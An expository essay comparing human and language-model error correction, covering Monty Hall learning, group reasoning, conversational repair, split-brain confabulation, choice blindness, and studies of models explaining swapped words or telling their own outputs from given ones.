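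A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You choose a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then offers to let you switch to the last closed door. Switching wins with probability 2/3, because your first choice is wrong two times in three and switching wins whenever it is wrong. Most people think the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car and keep their first choice.

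In *The Monty Hall Dilemma*, Granberg and Brown (1995) had people play the game 50 times and see the result of each round. The share who switched doors rose from about 10% in the early rounds to a little over half by the end. Feedback helped, but many people still kept their first choice after dozens of rounds.

In *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (Herbranson and Schroeder, 2010), pigeons did better than students at learning to switch in versions of the Monty Hall problem. The pigeons chose among three lit keys instead of doors, and the prize was food instead of a car. After a pigeon pecked one key, one of the other two was turned off, and the bird then pecked either its original key or the remaining one. The birds switched on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Students who played a similar game 200 times switched about 57% of the time at the start and 66% at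 the end.

If s is the share of rounds in which a player switches, the chance of winning is

s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3 = (1 + s) / 3.

The pigeons eventually won about 65% of the time and the students about 55%. The students may have been matching the odds, switching about two-thirds of the time because switching won about two-thirds of the time. People often do this when they look for a pattern in random results. The pigeons had a month of training, so the experiment doesn't show that pigeons learn faster than students.

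Learning to switch is not evidence that pigeons understand probability, and people can learn to switch without gaining that understanding. In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall Problem*, Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty (2003) had people practice on a similar card game. Afterwards they were more likely to switch in the Monty Hall problem, but their judgments of the probabilities were no better.

Suppose the rules change so that the host offers a switch only when your first choice was right. Switching now always loses. Someone who understands why switching worked before can see this at once, while someone who has only learned to switch has to lose several times first. In the terms used for models, feedback improved people's answers to one version of a problem without making them sensitive to a change in its conditions.

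### Correction by other people

Other people can supply the explanation that a win or loss leaves out. Wason's card puzzle, which few people solve alone, shows how much this can help. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the puzzle to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups.

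The groups' 75% success rate is much higher than it would be if groups succeeded only when one member already knew the answer and convinced the rest. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that a group contains at least one solver is 1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 38% for a group of five and 43% for a group of six. The 75% is imprecise because there were only 20 groups, but it suggests that some groups found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. Moshman and Geil concluded that the groups had built better arguments together and had not just copied someone or given in to pressure.

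Group members corrected each other by raising objections, such as pointing out that the 3 can't break the rule whatever is on its back. No one told the groups whether they were right. Wason's puzzle suits this kind of correction because a good explanation of the answer is easy to check. Discussion is less reliable when a question has no answer that members can demonstrate to each other, and people who already agree may just become more extreme.

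Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. This would explain why people thinking alone mostly look for reasons to support what they already believe. This habit is a poor way to find the truth, but a sensible way to prepare one side of a debate, as long as somebody else argues the other side. Their account also predicts that people will be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own.

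Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested that prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later they evaluated explanations that seemed to come from other people, but one of the explanations was their own. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. This is good evidence that people can recognize many of their own errors when they think someone else made them. It doesn't settle why reasoning evolved, since people might be lenient with their own arguments because they have already thought them through and see no need to do it again.

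The result closely resembles Tsui's finding that models without reasoning training have a blind spot for their own errors. However, discussion helped models less, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a simple vote. Copies of one model are more likely than students in a group to share the same mistakes and knowledge.

In ordinary conversation, people correct misunderstandings all the time. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied recordings of informal conversation in 12 languages from around the world. On average, a listener signaled a problem with what someone had just said about once every 1.4 minutes, or some 43 times an hour. All 12 languages had the same three ways of doing it:

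- An open request, such as "Huh?", signals only that there is a problem.
- A specific request, such as "Who?", identifies the part that caused it.
- An offer, such as "You mean Amina?", proposes an interpretation for the speaker to confirm or correct.

These exchanges mostly repair what people hear or understand, rather than what they believe. If two friends both think that 12 and 13 make 26, neither has a reason to say "Huh?" But repair does keep people from building the rest of a conversation on a misunderstanding. Models often made that mistake when Laban and colleagues revealed tasks to them in pieces.

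Dingemanse and colleagues also found that listeners tend to use the most specific kind of repair they can. Someone who heard everything except the name asks "Who?" instead of "Huh?", so the speaker has to repeat only one word. The traveler in Morosini and colleagues' example, who rejected one flight after another, gave the assistant much less information. Asking "Did you think I wanted to leave before six?" would have identified the mistake after the first wrong flight.

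## Human reasoning without feedback, and how far the comparison holds

Feedback can correct a belief only if something contradicts it. People hold many beliefs that nothing ever contradicts, including beliefs about why they did something.

### Reasons for actions with a hidden cause

Some patients with epilepsy have had surgery to cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech. It also controls the right hand and receives visual information from the right of where the person is looking. The right half controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left. After the surgery, the half that controls speech has no direct access to visual information that reached only the other half.

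In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment in which he and Joseph LeDoux showed a bird's foot to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowstorm to the right half. The patient then pointed to a related picture with each hand, choosing a chicken with the right and a shovel with the left. The researchers asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The speaking left half of the brain hadn't seen the snow, so the correct answer was "I don't know", but the patient immediately replied that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

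This is confabulation in its original, psychological sense. The story fitted everything the speaking half of the brain had seen, so the patient had no reason to doubt it. The researchers knew it was false because they had chosen both pictures.

Gazzaniga attributes such stories to an "interpreter" in the left half, which he thinks is always looking for explanations, in healthy people too. He cites a game in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. It appears at the top 80% of the time, in random order. Rats learn to choose the top every time and are right 80% of the time, and so does the right half of a split brain. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time. That is the score they would get by choosing the top at random on 80% of guesses:

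0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The students in the Monty Hall experiment may have matched the odds in the same way. But split-brain patients are rare and differ from one another. Gazzaniga writes that his first three patients were unusual, so the location of the interpreter is less certain than the finding that split-brain patients confabulate.

### Choices that people never made

People with healthy brains also explain choices they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

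Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13%. Including the swaps they mentioned later, they detected no more than 26%. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some of these explanations must have been invented, as when someone said they had chosen a woman for her dark hair, though the woman they had chosen was blonde. Others still reflected the original choice. For example, someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness."

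Many people may notice the swap and say nothing. In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, with eight swaps each. They objected at once to 56% of the swaps. After learning about the trick, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

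The 84% may overstate how many swaps people noticed at the time, because someone who remembers both the photograph they chose and the one that appeared can work out afterwards that they were different. Eight swaps also give people more chances to become suspicious than three do, and only 10 of the 41 objected to the first swap. Still, the pupil measurements are good evidence that 13% understates how often people notice. They don't show that people's explanations are reliable, because eight of the ten who never objected admitted giving reasons for choices they hadn't made.

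Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of task that supplies human feedback for training models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers, and four times each had to justify the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, although 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the trick. One person preferred an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. Because the swaps came after the choices, the results cast more doubt on raters' explanations than on their ratings.

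Wu also told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models had an advantage over people because their original choice and reasons were still in the context, while people had to rely on memory. When the first reply contained only the choice and no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rate rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six almost never accepted the claim in either version.

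The closest parallel to the shovel experiment is *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), which tested 19 open-weight models on simple factual questions. Every time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with a word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the word "scarf" and wrote that it had been trying to be playful. Other models attributed the odd word to a typing error or a mistake in the user's question. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been replaced.

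Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token the model gave probability p. In the eight tokens after a swap, every model's average surprisal was higher than in its normal answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the typical probability of a chosen token fell to about 58% of its normal value (e^(−0.54) ≈ 0.58).

Cetoli concludes that every model registers the tampering internally, even if its reply doesn't mention it. This goes further than the evidence, because any strange text is harder to continue, whoever wrote it. The program also replaced every "the" in the models' comments about the odd word, which made it difficult for them to report it clearly. But like the patient, the models did invent a plausible reason for something whose cause they couldn't see.

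### Gaps that daily life doesn't expose

A zipper works whether or not its owner understands it, so using one every day does little to correct a false belief about how it works. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of such things. People rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, and later rated their understanding again.

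People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so a general loss of confidence after any kind of test can't fully account for the drop.

Someone who tries to explain how a zipper works can discover that they don't understand it, without receiving any new information about zippers. This counts against the premise that errors persist without external feedback, as does models' success in revising their own answers to SAT problems. But the person still has to find out how a zipper works.

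### Images without sensory input

Losing sensory input can also make people see things that aren't there. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight have visual hallucinations without having dementia or a psychiatric illness. According to *Charles Bonnet Syndrome associated with unilateral vision loss*, the most widely accepted theory is that the visual areas of the brain become overactive when they lose their normal input.

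*Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* (Christoph, Boden and colleagues, 2024) reports the syndrome in 13 of 50 patients at a German eye clinic. Eight of the 13 saw animals or animal-like creatures, often cats. Most of the hallucinations lasted only seconds. Six patients knew from the start that the images were unreal, six did not, and there was no answer for the remaining patient.

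Patients who are fooled at first often soon realize that their hallucinations aren't real. The hallucinations usually involve only vision, so a patient may notice that a hallucinated cat makes no sound or can't be touched. However, many doctors diagnose the syndrome only in patients who know that the images are unreal, so some studies probably overestimate how common this insight is.

The syndrome fits the idea that perception is constrained hallucination, since images appear when the senses stop constraining the brain's guesses. It is only an analogy for what models do. An overactive visual area has little in common with training that favors likely text and rewards guessing, even though people call both results "hallucination."

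### Telling memory from imagination

You may remember locking the front door when you only thought about locking it. Reality monitoring is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from something you perceived or something you imagined. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed that people judge this from the qualities of the memory. Memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sensations and the setting, while memories of imagined ones contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. A word that comes to mind without effort leaves few such traces, and people are more likely to think they read it somewhere.

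In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave a version of this task to six open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, none among the most capable models. In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and copied the second, or received only the first word and supplied the second itself. It then had to identify whether the second word had been given or was its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

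When the question came straight after each pair, every model identified all of its own words. In a second experiment, the models worked through a list of 10 or 20 pairs before answering the questions. In half of these runs, they received feedback, including whether each answer was right.

| | Given words identified | Own words identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
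| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. Without feedback, the models tended to answer that a word had been given. Feedback removed this tendency but did not improve their average accuracy.

The averages combine very different results. Let H be the share of its own words that a model calls its own, and F the share of given words that it wrongly calls its own. A standard measure of how well it can tell them apart is

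d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that can't tell the two kinds of word apart has a d′ of 0. On the shorter lists, feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's d′ from 2.01 to 2.28. Gemma 3 12B's d′ with feedback was −0.95, which means that it tended to give the opposite of the right answer.

The models' confidence barely indicated whether they were right. Within the same run, average confidence was only 0.001 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It was 0.06 points higher without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback didn't improve this because it never explained why an answer was wrong. The models also copied given words less reliably when they received feedback. If a model replaces a given word with its own, the question about that word's source no longer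 has a clear answer.

People are also far from perfect on similar tasks, though they usually do well above chance. They often mistake words they imagined for words they saw. In one study that Ranjan and colleagues cite, people were as sure of their wrong answers about imagined words as of their right ones. The comparison is rough because the studies had different designs, and because people had to remember the words while the models might have been able to reread them, though some of the longer conversations may have been cut short because Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default setting.

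Models respond to being told where an answer came from. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model tended to stick to an answer when it appeared as the model's own, but not when the prompt attributed it to another model. People are similarly lenient with their own arguments until they think someone else made them. But in the model experiment, the researchers supplied the source, so the model didn't have to work it out.

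### The case against the comparison

In *Humans versus Machines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the resemblance between human and model errors is superficial. People say false things because they lie, misremember or fail to think, among other reasons. In his view, models produce true and false statements by the same process of reconstructing likely words, with no step that checks the facts.

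In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, published in Scientific American, Walter Quattrociocchi argues that models can't check what they write against the world. He compares them to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. The doctor's explanations might sound right, but patients would lose trust once they learned where the knowledge came from.

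Marcus is right that similar errors can have different causes. For example, a treatment for Charles Bonnet syndrome would not stop a model from inventing birthdays. The same kind of check can still help both people and models. A search can expose an invented citation whether a person or a model wrote it.

Some language models can now check their facts. A model with a search engine can compare its answer with a source, and a model that runs its code can discover that a file it has never seen contains a comma. A chatbot that answers from its parameters alone can't do either, but it can sometimes catch a mistake by going over its work.

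Bodily contact with the world is also a less reliable check than the example of the doctor suggests, because it corrects a belief only if being wrong leads to a different result. Even the experienced doctors in Morgan and colleagues' survey greatly overestimated the chance of pneumonia, and having a body didn't help split-brain patients explain correctly why they had chosen the shovel.

In an experiment, Quattrociocchi and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but he reports that the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to facts and experience. This shows that the justifications differed, but it is weaker evidence about how either group reached its ratings, because the choice blindness experiments show that people can give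 convincing reasons that had nothing to do with their choice.

### Four points of comparison

People and models can be alike in one respect and different in another, and the evidence is better for some comparisons than for others.

| | People | Models | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| When feedback arrives | Within seconds, much later or never | Within seconds from a tool, often never in a chat | Evidence |
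| Whether it changes lasting memory | Often | Not during ordinary use, apart from saved notes | Evidence |
| Whether they seek it | Often in conversation, less often for their own beliefs | Sometimes, if they have tools | Mostly analogy |
| Whether they sense their own uncertainty | Partly | Partly | Evidence about each, but analogy between the causes |

How quickly feedback arrives depends more on the task than on whether a person or a model is doing it. An error message reaches a programmer and a coding agent equally fast. A doctor may never learn that the antibiotics they prescribed were unnecessary, and a developer may never learn that their chatbot gave bad advice.

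The clearest difference between people and chatbots is lasting memory. People often still remember a correction a week later, while a chatbot normally keeps it only for the current conversation. This difference comes from how developers run the models, so it doesn't depend on an analogy with the brain. Saved notes can help, but false ones can mislead a model, as happened to the agent that kept looking for a tomato instead of a mug. Memory can mislead people too, as it did the doctor who spread typhoid and remembered every case that seemed to prove him right.

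It is less clear whether people or models seek correction more. Listeners ask for clarification dozens of times an hour, but people solving Wason's puzzle tend to overlook the card that could prove the rule wrong. In Christoph and colleagues' study, 10 of the 13 patients had never consulted a doctor about their hallucinations. Coding agents run tests, but the models in Laban and colleagues' conversations often guessed at missing details instead of asking. None of these studies gave people and models the same task and counted how often each sought correction, so the claim that people seek it more rests mostly on analogy.

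Both people's and models' confidence sometimes predicts their accuracy. Weather forecasters are very good at judging how likely they are to be right, while doctors are often poor at it. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but the confidence ratings in Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test gave users almost no information about accuracy. How well confidence predicts accuracy therefore varies with the task in people, and with both the task and the training in models.

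There is no good evidence yet that people's reactions to swapped photographs and models' reactions to swapped words have a similar cause. People's pupils widened at swaps they didn't mention, and models became less certain of their next words even when they wrote nothing about the swapped word. Both reactions look like signs of detecting a swap without reporting it, but pupils widen for many reasons, and any strange text can make a model less certain.
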